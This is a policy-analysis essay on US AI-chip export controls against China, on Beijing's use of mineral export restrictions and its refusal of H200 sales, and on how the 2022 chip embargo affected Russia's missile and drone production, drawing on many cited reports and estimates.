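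A 16-fold difference in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to about 3.25 months of lag. A fourfold gain is two doublings, or 6.5 months, which is the whole difference between the expected and actual lag. These figures therefore leave no room for Chinese developers to have improved efficiency more than their American rivals did. If Chan is right that such improvements matter, the institute overestimates the effect of distillation.

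Some people argue that the controls sped up China's AI progress. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), by Hugging Face, which hosts most open models, says that chip shortages probably encouraged many of China's innovations. But the controls brought Chinese models closer to American ones only if the gains in efficiency outweighed the loss of the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could otherwise have bought.

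AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that controls make computing power about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, so without controls the same budgets could have bought 1.6 times as much. For the shortage to have helped these companies overall, it would have to have made their models more than 1.6 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, and American companies would have to have failed to copy the improvements. The second condition is hard to meet when Chinese developers publish their methods. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that a lack of computing power had repeatedly slowed their research in the past year, which also counts against the idea that the shortage helped them overall.

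The opposite claim is that China would be further ahead without the controls. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says Chinese companies stay close through talent, loopholes and distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting its competitors, just as Nvidia has one in selling to China. The claim also depends on the counterfactual question of how many more chips Chinese companies would have bought and how much better their models would have become.

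By a rough calculation from the figures above, having 1.6 times as much computing power, or about two-thirds of a doubling, would cut China's lag by 2.2 months, from six and a half months to a little over four. If investors had also doubled Chinese companies' budgets because chips were easier to get, the companies would have 3.2 times as much computing power, and the lag would shrink to about a month. Spending matters this much because Chinese companies spent only about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, by AI Futures Project's estimate. With those budgets, China would have much less computing power than the United States even without controls.

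The controls have therefore probably slowed Chinese models, perhaps by a few months, though this estimate relies on rough figures from groups that mostly favour controls. ChinaTalk cites an analysis in which Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese companies, which could only have rented or smuggled them. If he is right, China's lag is small partly because the controls did not fully cut off its supply, and the lag does not show how well its developers could do without American chips.

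Chinese companies' growing share of China's AI chip market does not prove that the controls sped up the country's chip industry. Chan notes that these companies supplied 41 per cent of the market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 per cent before 2023. If Nvidia could have sold freely, Huawei and its Chinese competitors would almost certainly have had fewer customers. But without any controls, Huawei could also have kept using TSMC's best factories and buying foreign memory. The controls gave it a bigger market but made it harder to produce chips for that market, so it may not be making more or better chips than it otherwise would have.

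Chan expects the controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term and perhaps speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term. Epoch AI predicted in July 2025 that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for at least a few years but could train on Chinese ones at a higher cost. DeepSeek's V5 may soon show how high that cost is. A strong model trained mainly on Ascend chips would show that Huawei's hardware can support advanced training, but Huawei would still have to make enough chips for other developers.

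## Bargaining between Washington and Beijing over chips and minerals

While Chinese companies looked for ways around the chip controls, the Chinese government began in 2023 to restrict exports of several metals that chipmakers, carmakers and arms manufacturers need. China dominates the supply of these metals, and by the end of 2025 the restrictions had helped win American concessions on chips. Washington then went further and offered China a better chip, but Beijing turned away most of the supply.

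The table lists the main cut-offs. Nexperia, in the last row, is a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner.

| Start | What the supplier withheld | Demand | Who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Chinese gallium and germanium, unless licensed | None stated | Nobody; Washington tightened its chip controls in October |
| December 2024 | Chinese gallium, germanium and antimony for American buyers | None stated | Nobody, until the truce of late 2025 |
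| April 2025 | Seven Chinese rare earths and their magnets, unless licensed | Removal of new American tariffs | Both sides cut tariffs in May |
| May 2025 | American chip-design software, ethane and aircraft parts | Faster rare-earth licences | Both; Washington also allowed H20 sales |
| October 2025 | More Chinese rare earths, and foreign goods containing them | An end to new American controls and tariffs | Both suspended their latest controls |
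| October 2025 | Nexperia's car chips, packaged in China | An end to Dutch intervention in the company | The Dutch government, in part |

### From gallium to rare earths

Gallium and germanium go into radio chips, infrared lenses and solar cells for satellites. In July 2023, nine months after the first broad American chip controls, Beijing announced that exporters of the two metals would need licences from August. In December 2024, a day after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, Beijing banned the sale of both metals, antimony and some superhard materials to the United States. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium but only 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

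Beijing won no concessions from President Biden with the restrictions, and his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a month after the ban. Beijing had not said what would get the restrictions lifted, and some buyers found other routes. Reuters reported in 2025 that unusually large amounts of antimony were reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico.

China's restrictions on rare earth exports had a much faster effect. Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the small, powerful magnets in car motors and missiles. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the magnets. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The rule applied to every destination, so American buyers could not avoid it by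 ordering through a third country. Officials issued licences slowly, and in May Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week because it was short of magnets.

The two governments cut their tariffs that month, but Washington soon accused Beijing of holding back licences and responded by restricting exports of chip-design software, ethane and aircraft parts. In June China agreed to speed up the licences and Washington agreed to lift the new restrictions. In July Washington also let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, which it had blocked in April.

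American officials gave different reasons for the H20 decision. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked it to the agreement on magnets. According to Semafor's *Debatable* (2025), Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, argued that China would develop its own chips faster if it could not buy American ones. Nvidia had also lobbied for the sales. The mineral shortage therefore probably helped bring back the H20, but it was not the only cause.

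The dispute escalated again on 29 September 2025, when the United States put its affiliates rule into effect. Ten days later China announced much wider controls that copied American methods. Mondaq (2025) explains that they added five rare earths and covered foreign-made magnets and parts if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value. A listed motor part worth $1,000 would have needed Chinese permission if it contained one dollar's worth of Chinese rare earths. The controls also covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, much like the US foreign direct product rule, and companies at least half owned by companies on China's export control lists. Beijing would consider applications to export rare earths for advanced chip production case by case.

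Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff the next day, but on 30 October he and President Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. Trump trimmed his tariffs, while China promised to act against the fentanyl trade, resume buying American soybeans and keep exporting rare earths, according to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026). Washington suspended the affiliates rule, which was already in force, for a year. In exchange, China suspended its October controls, most of which had not yet taken effect, and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for about a year. It kept the licensing system it had introduced in April.

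### Why Washington gave way

A shortage of magnets can stop a car assembly line within weeks, because every new car uses some and manufacturers keep small stocks. A data centre that can't get new chips, by contrast, keeps running on its old ones. The American loss was therefore large from the start, and it would have shrunk slowly because new mines, refineries and magnet factories take years to build. In the concession model, the large initial loss and its slow decline both make giving in more attractive.

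The concessions were also small. China mostly got Washington to undo recent measures. The software restrictions had lasted about five weeks, the affiliates rule six weeks and the H20 ban three months. The main controls of October 2022 stayed in place. In the model's earlier example, the target lost 30 by conceding. If it had lost only 5, it would have conceded in all five cases, including those with fast substitution or a supplier it did not trust.

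This may also explain why the gallium ban failed. Biden would have had to give up controls he considered essential to national security, whereas Trump was asked to drop rules his officials had just written. But Trump was also more willing than Biden to trade controls away, and there are too few cases to tell how much the outcomes depended on the size of the demand and how much on the change of president.

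Beijing could also renew the threat whenever it liked, because its officials approved exports licence by licence. Schelling recommended this kind of repeatable threat. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports that American officials repeatedly complained about how slowly magnets were arriving, even under the truce.

China's leverage over minerals may have had its greatest effect in deterring new US controls. As of July 2026, the Commerce Department had added no Chinese companies to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to a congressman quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. The department had reportedly held back more than 100 listings, including DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Bresnick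 (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, describes Washington as "spooked" by the rare-earth controls. China was more successful at deterring new controls than it had been at getting Biden to drop old ones, as Schelling would have expected.

The United States has responded to its dependence much as China did, by paying for alternatives. In 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine. In November 2026 Trump promoted mineral deals with Australia, India and Japan to reduce reliance on any single supplier, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. If these efforts succeed, they will greatly weaken China's threat, but that will take years.

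### Nexperia and the car industry

China used the same kind of pressure on the Netherlands. Nexperia, owned since 2019 by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Wingtech was on the Entity List, so the American affiliates rule put Nexperia at risk of restrictions too. On 30 September 2025, a day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, saying it wanted to stop the company moving operations to China. A Dutch court then removed Wingtech's founder from Nexperia's management and took away most of Wingtech's voting rights.

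Nexperia packaged many of its chips in Dongguan, China, and Beijing banned their export in early October. Car factories soon ran short, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. After the Busan meeting, China began exempting chips for civilian use. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, after China had restored some of the supply, so this looks more like an exchange of concessions than a Dutch surrender.

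Beijing also got less than it wanted. The Dutch government could suspend its own order, but it had no power over the court's decision, and Wingtech still does not control Nexperia. ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026) reports that the court's administrators have proposed leaving Wingtech with the Chinese business while outside investors take a majority of the rest. Wingtech rejected this as expropriation.

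Each side has since gone to court in its own country. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others, alleging that they built a separate Chinese supply chain to compete with it. Wingtech has sued in China for about $1.2 billion, and on 2 November 2026 a court in Dongguan barred several Nexperia managers and companies from selling shares or patents. The Amsterdam court has ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*. Wingtech says the order has no effect in China.

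The chip shortage has eased, but Nexperia "remains fractured along national lines", according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*. China's cut-off was effective because carmakers could not quickly approve another supplier, even for a very cheap part. That experience gives them a reason not to rely on one Chinese packaging plant again.

### An offer that Beijing mostly refused

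In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory, and is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. A January rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, provided Nvidia could show that American customers had enough chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

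From December to May, Chinese companies sought 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips, but the Commerce Department approved only 879,000, according to congressional data cited in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The approved chips would provide as much computing power as at least 879,000 H100s, which is about what Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 output.

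Very few of them reached mainland China. Beijing had been discouraging purchases of American chips since July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, and state media called that chip unsafe and outdated. In November 2025 the government told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. After Trump's announcement, Chinese officials reportedly said they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research.

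Beijing's position then shifted several times. In January 2026 it gave ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba preliminary approval to buy more than 400,000 chips. In March Nvidia had Chinese clearance to sell to many customers, according to *Nvidia cracks Beijing’s nod for H200 chip sales* (Freifeld, Cherney and Mo, 2026). But Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reports that by May Nvidia had delivered none of the chips, and buyers had pulled back after new guidance from Beijing.

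The first sizeable deliveries came in the summer, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. Together, these were about 2 per cent of the number Washington had approved by May. Beijing wanted most of the remaining licensed chips to go to Hong Kong, which has too little data-centre capacity for them. Tom's Hardware calculates in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* that the roughly 500,000 H200s Nvidia was holding, largely for Chinese customers, would need about 625 megawatts. Hong Kong's data centres have a total capacity of about 581 megawatts. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

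Protecting Huawei is the most likely reason for the refusal. If Chinese companies could buy as many Nvidia chips as they liked, many would stop buying Huawei's, and the government's long effort to replace American technology would suffer. Clayton and colleagues' model predicts this behaviour. The few approvals fit this explanation too. DeepSeek's founder says in a leaked transcript, which the company has not confirmed, that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a model and got 16,000. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* suggests that Beijing let in some H200s because of this shortage.

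Beijing also had little reason to trust the offer. Washington had blocked the H20 and then allowed it again within three months, and it could reverse its decision on the H200 too. Bresnick argues that a pause in the controls does not change China's expectation of another cut-off, so Beijing keeps subsidising its own chipmakers whichever chips Washington allows it to buy. The US government also required the chips to pass through American territory so that it could collect its 25 per cent of each sale, and Chinese officials reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities.

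The refusal may have been partly a bargaining tactic. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory. More foreign memory would let Huawei make more of its own chips, whereas H200s would compete with them. Chinese companies could also rent newer Blackwell chips abroad until November 2026, which made the H200 less valuable to them.

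The episode suggests that restoring supply can be a weak reward. The government that makes the concessions may not want the same things as the companies that use the chips, and it can refuse a shipment that they are eager to buy. The reward also loses value as the target invests in a substitute. Beijing might have valued an offer of H200s more in 2022, before it had spent so much on replacing them.

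However, Washington did not offer the H200 in return for a specific Chinese concession, so Beijing's refusal does not prove that it would reject the chips as part of a deal. The refusal does weaken Hassett's argument that selling chips would slow the Chinese chip industry. He may have been right about the effect of unrestricted sales, but Beijing saw the same risk and limited them.

### The truce and the November 2026 rule

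The truce rested partly on an unwritten understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing, according to The Business Times. Both governments could end the arrangement quickly, and they renewed it for short periods. In September 2026 they extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was buying the soybeans it had promised but not enough other farm products, as *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports. Short renewals ease the commitment problem that Fearon described.

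Xi visited Washington that same week. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A new Board of Trade also began work. The summit brought no major breakthrough, and neither government accepted any limit on the AI systems it could develop.

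On 16 November the Commerce Department released its rule on rented chips. The timing owed much to American politics. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after reports of an affair with an alleged Chinese spy. Both events strengthened officials who wanted tighter controls. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures only "if the US persists" and urged Washington to settle the dispute through talks.

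The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, and the United States did not withdraw it. NDTV reports that China called the talks constructive and that both sides promised more cooperation on AI. The two countries also planned to cut tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods, but initial accounts gave no start date.

China could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire on 27 November. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that it instead extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. China kept its general licence requirements and a separate ban on sales to the American military. At about the same time, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft, which helped meet a pledge from a summit in May.

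Relations worsened again at the end of the month. Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. The rate was in line with the existing agreement but could double if talks collapsed. On 30 November Washington warned American companies that new Chinese laws had made the country a riskier place to do business, according to Martin's *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*. On the same day Beijing announced export controls on advanced legged robots, effective 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes the controls as a response to America's July restrictions on foreign robots. By early December China had announced no countermeasure that it linked to the chip rule. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

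### Why Beijing kept talking

The order of events gives little support to the argument, which supporters of the chip controls could make, that the pressure led China to negotiate. The AI channel came after nearly a year in which Washington had mostly loosened its controls, and before the November rule tightened them. The two governments had also held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, while the Biden administration was still tightening controls, so talks have taken place under both policies. China's shortage of computing power may have made it more interested, but a channel for reporting accidents requires so little of Beijing that no pressure is needed to explain its agreement. In the trade talks, minerals gave Washington more reason to negotiate than chips gave Beijing.

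Another view is that the talks continued despite the controls. This fits November 2026, when Xi received Trump two days after the Chinese government had denounced the rule, but it does not explain why Beijing was so patient. Analysts suggest Xi wants calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027 and sees Trump as a friend within a divided administration. Trump gave Xi some reason to think so by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang, a prominent supporter of chip sales to China. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said Beijing was giving Washington time to decide what it wanted, and that Beijing still had "many options".

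Beijing may also be using the truce to gain time, since it keeps the remaining foreign supplies coming while Chinese factories expand. Much of what Beijing did during the truce fits this view. In December 2025 it required chipmakers to buy at least half of their equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. In April 2026 it gave itself new powers to punish companies and states that discriminate against Chinese supply chains. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong says the priority is to end China's reliance on the United States "within the next two to three years".

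Beijing's refusal of the H200s is harder to explain as playing for time. A government that expected another cut-off would probably import as many chips as it could first, as Huawei did in 2019. Beijing seems to have cared more about keeping customers for Chinese chips than about stockpiling American ones. Playing for time still explains more of the sequence than the other two views, though the United States is doing much the same with minerals. If both countries are playing for time, the truce depends on their still needing each other's supplies, and either may become less willing to compromise once it has a substitute.

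*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) simulated the dispute by having language models play 13 parties to the October 2022 controls, including both governments, chipmakers and AI companies. The models formed 77 coalitions, none of which joined American and Chinese parties, whereas the real governments struck a deal in Busan. When the researchers told the models to look for partners on the other side, 37 of 72 coalitions included both American and Chinese parties. As Le and colleagues acknowledge, the outcome depended heavily on the instructions. The models' training data may also have covered how the real dispute developed. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about what governments will do.

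## Russia's weapons industry after the 2022 chip embargo

Russia lost most of its direct supply of Western chips soon after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. By mid-2025 it was building about four times as many missiles a month as in 2022, according to Ukrainian estimates. This growth does not prove that the controls failed, though many people think it does, because Russia might have built even more missiles with free access to parts. The evidence is good on whether imports fell, weaker on whether Russia made fewer weapons than it otherwise would have, and very thin on whether the controls affected its war aims.

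### The controls and the priority list

The American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), took effect on 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion. The European Union, Britain, Japan and others adopted similar rules, and the coalition has 39 members, according to the bureau's *Exporting Commercial Goods*. The EU said it wanted to weaken Russia's economic base, deprive it of critical technologies and curtail its ability to wage war, which are mainly aims of denial.

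The coalition then agreed on which goods mattered most. The bureau's *Common High Priority List* (2024) names 50 customs categories that Russia seeks for its weapons programmes. Integrated circuits are in the top tier because guided weapons need them and Russia does not make its own. Lower tiers include radio and navigation equipment, bearings, optical parts and computer-controlled machine tools.

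### How far imports fell

*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024), a study mainly from the Kyiv School of Economics, used Russian customs records of individual shipments to track imports of priority goods. In the 14 months before the controls, Russia imported an average of $1.04 billion of these goods a month. Imports averaged $565 million a month from March to July 2022, a fall of 45.5 per cent. They recovered to $932 million a month in the first ten months of 2023, 10 per cent below the average before the controls.

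Even that 10 per cent fall may reflect stockpiling before the war. Russia imported $1.59 billion of these goods a month in the last quarter of 2021. Without those three months, the pre-war monthly average is about $0.89 billion, and imports in 2023 were about 5 per cent above it.

Studies of wider groups of goods find a larger lasting fall in imports. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, identified about 72,000 sanctioned combinations of product and exporting country. Russian imports of these fell by 55 per cent relative to unsanctioned imports. Purchases of the same products from friendlier countries, such as China and Turkey, rose by nearly 150 per cent and offset about half of the loss. Total imports of sanctioned products were 27 per cent lower through 2023.

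Korhonen and Simola (2024), two economists at the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), happened to get the same figure from other data in *High-priority battlefield items and television sets*. They added up the sanctioned machinery and electronics that 40 countries reported selling to Russia. Monthly sales from sanctioning countries fell from $2.4 billion in 2021 to $0.3 billion in 2023, while sales from the other countries rose from $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion. Total monthly sales therefore fell from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion.

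KSE's newer estimates for priority goods are harder to reconcile with its first one. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) find that imports fell by more than half for an extended period and have not returned to pre-war levels. But complete Russian customs records are not available after 2023, so they rely on the sales that other countries report. In the previous edition, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) acknowledge that this method misses a meaningful amount of trade. The United Arab Emirates, for example, supplied about 5 per cent of these imports in 2023 but publishes no product data. The true fall is probably less than half, and the Russian records are the better guide for 2023.

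China's share of Russia's priority imports rose from 25–30 per cent before the war to about 75 per cent or more. However, many of the goods arriving from China and other third countries were not Chinese. Companies based in coalition countries accounted for at least 44 per cent of the priority goods Russia imported in the first ten months of 2023. Egorov and colleagues find that goods originating in sanctioning countries made up about two-thirds of the increase in sanctioned imports from countries friendly to Russia. At least in the early years, Russia mostly evaded the embargo rather than finding substitutes.

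Russia has found some products easier to replace than others. By 2025, 95 per cent of its reported imports of static converters, which change one form of electrical current into another, came from China. Processors were harder to replace. Hong Kong became the main source of integrated circuits, but it sold Russia less each month than Dutch suppliers alone had, and many of the circuits it sold are probably Western. For bearings and optical parts, Russia turned to Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, and its total imports may hardly have fallen.

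### Pressure on banks and the price Russia paid

In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Astrov (2024) reports in *Russia Monitor* that payment difficulties then reduced Russian imports despite strong demand at home.

The effect could be sudden, as it was in India. Indian monthly sales to Russia of one tier of priority goods, which includes electronic components and navigation equipment, rose from at most about $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. The US deputy treasury secretary had reportedly warned Indian banks in July, though India may also have had its own reasons to limit the trade. Banks have much more to lose from American sanctions than they earn from a few Russian payments, which fits the earlier argument that finance is easier to police than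 goods. *A game of cat and mouse*, from the Polish research centre OSW, describes financial restrictions as the most effective measure so far. The pressure has since eased, with new American sanctions listings slowing to "an inconsistent trickle, at best", according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

Russia also pays more for sanctioned goods. *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (Ma, 2025) describes a BOFIT study which found that the median price of those from China rose 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for those from other countries. The value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose 76 per cent while the quantity fell 13 per cent, so their average price roughly doubled (1.76/0.87 = 2.02).

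KSE reports a much larger premium of about 300 per cent in 2025, meaning Russia paid four times as much as China's other customers for priority goods. KSE's figure compares Russia with other buyers, and part of that gap existed before the war, whereas BOFIT measured a rise over time. Russia may also buy more expensive models within the same customs category. Across all its suppliers, Russia paid a premium of under 50 per cent over world prices for most of the war.

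Because prices rose, import values understate the fall in the quantity of goods. If spending falls by 10 per cent and prices rise by half, the quantity falls by 40 per cent. Astrov estimates that the quantities of different priority goods in 2023 ranged from 60 to 170 per cent of their 2021 levels.

The extra cost is small relative to Russia's military spending. In 2023 Russia was buying priority goods at a rate of about $11 billion a year. If it paid a 50 per cent premium, a third of that was markup, so the controls cost it under $4 billion a year. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated Russian military spending in 2023 at $109 billion.

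### Missiles and drones

By early 2024 Ukrainian investigators had identified 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons. Companies in coalition countries had produced 95 per cent of them, including 72 per cent from American companies, while Chinese companies had produced 4 per cent. Some parts may have come from pre-war stocks. But specialists who took the weapons apart saw no clear shift to Russian or Chinese substitutes, and Ukrainian authorities still regularly find controlled Western parts. Some weapons do now contain more Chinese parts. For example, the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes Chinese camera lenses on newer attack drones.

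Estimates of output come mostly from Ukrainian military intelligence. The table draws on Bilousova and colleagues and three news reports: The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's ballistic missile production up at least 66% over past year*, RBC-Ukraine's *Russia speeding up missile production, intelligence shows growing stockpiles*, and NV's *Intel confirms drop in Russian ballistic missile output*. The Iskander-M is Russia's main short-range ballistic missile.

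| Date | Missiles a month, main types | Iskander-M a month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 50 | – | Bilousova and colleagues |
| End of 2023 | About 115 | – | Bilousova and colleagues |
| May 2024 | – | 40 | The Kyiv Independent |
| June 2025 | Up to 195 | Up to 60 | RBC-Ukraine |
| July 2026 | 160, for the same six types as in 2025 | About 50 | NV |

The apparent fall in 2026 is doubtful. In August the deputy head of the same agency said Russia had built 87 Kh-101 cruise missiles in July, not the 60 in NV's list, and that ballistic missile production had risen significantly (The Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's military intelligence reveals Russian missile production figures 'exceeding monthly targets'*).

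Ukraine also has a reason to exaggerate Russia's missile production, because high figures strengthen its requests for air defences. *How Many Ballistic Missiles Is Russia Producing?*, from the newsletter Missile Matters, checks Ukraine's figures against other evidence. Procurement documents suggest that Russia ordered 598 Iskander-M missiles for 2024 and 643 for 2025, but it launched only about 200 to 250 in 2024 and 350 to 400 in 2025. Since Russia seems to fire missiles soon after building them, output was probably below the orders in both years, though it was still rising.

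Drone production has grown much faster. Russia launched 3,149 attack drones at Ukraine in 2023, according to Ukrainian air force data. By July 2026, Ukrainian intelligence thought Russia could build up to 4,000 Geran attack drones in a month, plus 5,000 decoys.

### Whether Russia would have built more

Russia has hired workers, expanded factories and spent far more on weapons since 2022, so output would have risen with or without the controls. If the controls kept missile production 20 per cent below its potential, then without them Russia would have been making about 244 missiles a month in June 2025 instead of 195, and Ukraine would have faced almost 600 more a year. Nobody has measured the actual effect, but growth in output does not rule out one of this size.

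The best evidence of harm to Russian companies comes from their accounts. Egorov and colleagues compared companies that had imported soon-to-be-sanctioned goods before the war with similar companies that had not. The importers' revenue fell by about 14 per cent relative to the others, and by about 18 per cent for importers in science and technology. Importers with military contracts suffered about as much as those without. The total value of government contracts that importers won fell by 31 per cent.

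Russian missile production also shows signs of delay and lower quality. *Strikes Against the Military Industry and Sanctions Derail Russia's Plans*, from the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi, argues that Russia missed its Iskander production targets. It notes that Russia's reserve stayed at 200 to 250 missiles from July 2025 to April 2026, so the missing missiles had not gone into storage. According to Missile Matters, monthly output may vary considerably with the supply of foreign components. In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence said that Russian factories were using simplified quality checks, and that Russia had stopped making the Kinzhal ballistic missile partly because it typically missed by 30 metres or more.

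Russia seems to have protected its supply of the parts it needed most. Egorov and colleagues found no significant fall in imports of a short list of components that Ukrainian intelligence considers critical to Russian weapons. If anything, spending on them rose. The lost imports were mainly less important goods, so their loss may have hurt the wider economy more than missile production.

Other causes can also explain the missed targets. Ukraine has been striking Russian weapons plants, and *Ukrainian intelligence data reveals drop in monthly Russian missile manufacturing* (NV, 2026) quotes an aviation expert who credited those strikes, not sanctions, with the drop. Ending Kinzhal production freed rocket fuel for other ballistic missiles, which suggests that fuel was scarce too. If so, more chips alone would not have increased missile production. The controls probably made Russian weapons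 more expensive and slowed some production, but not enough to stop missile numbers from rising.

### Why ordinary chips are harder to deny than AI chips

A guided missile can work with chips that are many years old and cost a few dollars. Companies all over the world make such chips for cars, washing machines and phones. KSE lists more than 250 companies whose products investigators have repeatedly found in Russian weapons. By contrast, nearly all leading AI chips outside China come from one manufacturer, TSMC.

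Russia's weapons industry and AI developers differ even more in the share of chip supply they need. Suppose Russia builds 195 missiles and 4,000 attack drones a month, with 200 foreign chips in each missile and 100 in each drone. It would need about 5.3 million chips a year. Chipmakers worldwide shipped about 1.15 trillion semiconductors in 2021, according to the US industry's trade association, so Russia would need about one in every 220,000. That total includes very simple parts, but the share would be tiny even without them. A developer that wants 100,000 Nvidia AI chips would need about one in every 59 that Nvidia is expected to produce in 2026.

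A price increase also matters more for AI chips than for weapons chips. If the weapons chips cost $10 each, quadrupling the price would raise Russia's yearly bill from $53 million to about $210 million, which a government at war can easily pay. The same increase would raise the cost of 100,000 AI chips, initially priced at $40,000 each, from $4 billion to $16 billion.

Risinger and colleagues find that Russia received a nearly negligible share of the coalition's exports of priority goods even before the war, while China received so much that onward sales to Russia were undetectable in the export totals.

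In one way, a missile factory is more exposed to a chip embargo than an AI developer is, because every missile uses up chips and the factory may have to stop when its stocks run out. But it can keep building the same design, so it does not have to keep buying newer chips.

### Russia's AI developers

Russia's best-known language models come from the technology company Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sberbank. Before the invasion, Yandex had three supercomputers with about 3,800 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and Sberbank had one with about 800. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, so the two companies together had about 1,400 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that China had 2.8 million.

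Some newer chips have reached Russia since. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that India had exported 1,111 high-end AI servers to Russia in five months. Each server can hold eight chips, so if all of them were filled with H100s, they added almost 8,900 H100s, about six times the computing power of the four pre-war machines. Small quantities are hard to stop, so a country that wants only a few thousand AI chips is in a similar position to one that wants chips for missiles. The smuggling of AI chips to China is much larger, but China also needs many more chips.

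Russian developers have also used Chinese models. Yandex trained a leading model in 2025 starting from the parameters of Alibaba's Qwen. Sberbank said it had trained its own model of about 700 billion parameters from scratch that year, so the controls have not stopped Russia from training large models. There is no reliable count of Russia's chips, so it is hard to say how much the controls have limited the size or quality of those models.

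### War aims and negotiations

The controls have not visibly changed what Russia wants. When American, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026, Russia wanted to discuss moving NATO back to its 1997 positions before any ceasefire, according to YAC News' *Russia demands talks on crippling NATO before Ukraine ceasefire* (2026). Russia had made much the same demand in December 2021, before the invasion and the controls. LBC's *Could the war in Ukraine be over in 2027?* reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called Russia's demands for Ukrainian territory "not realistic".

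Russia has kept negotiating. Its deputy foreign minister said in late November that he had no doubt another round of talks would take place, according to *Ukraine, Russia, US and Europe could hold talks before Christmas* (the Azerbaijani news agency Report, 2026). But the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, doubted that Russia was serious, according to *Marco Rubio casts doubt on Russian seriousness in peace talks, WSJ reports* (Hyatt, 2026).

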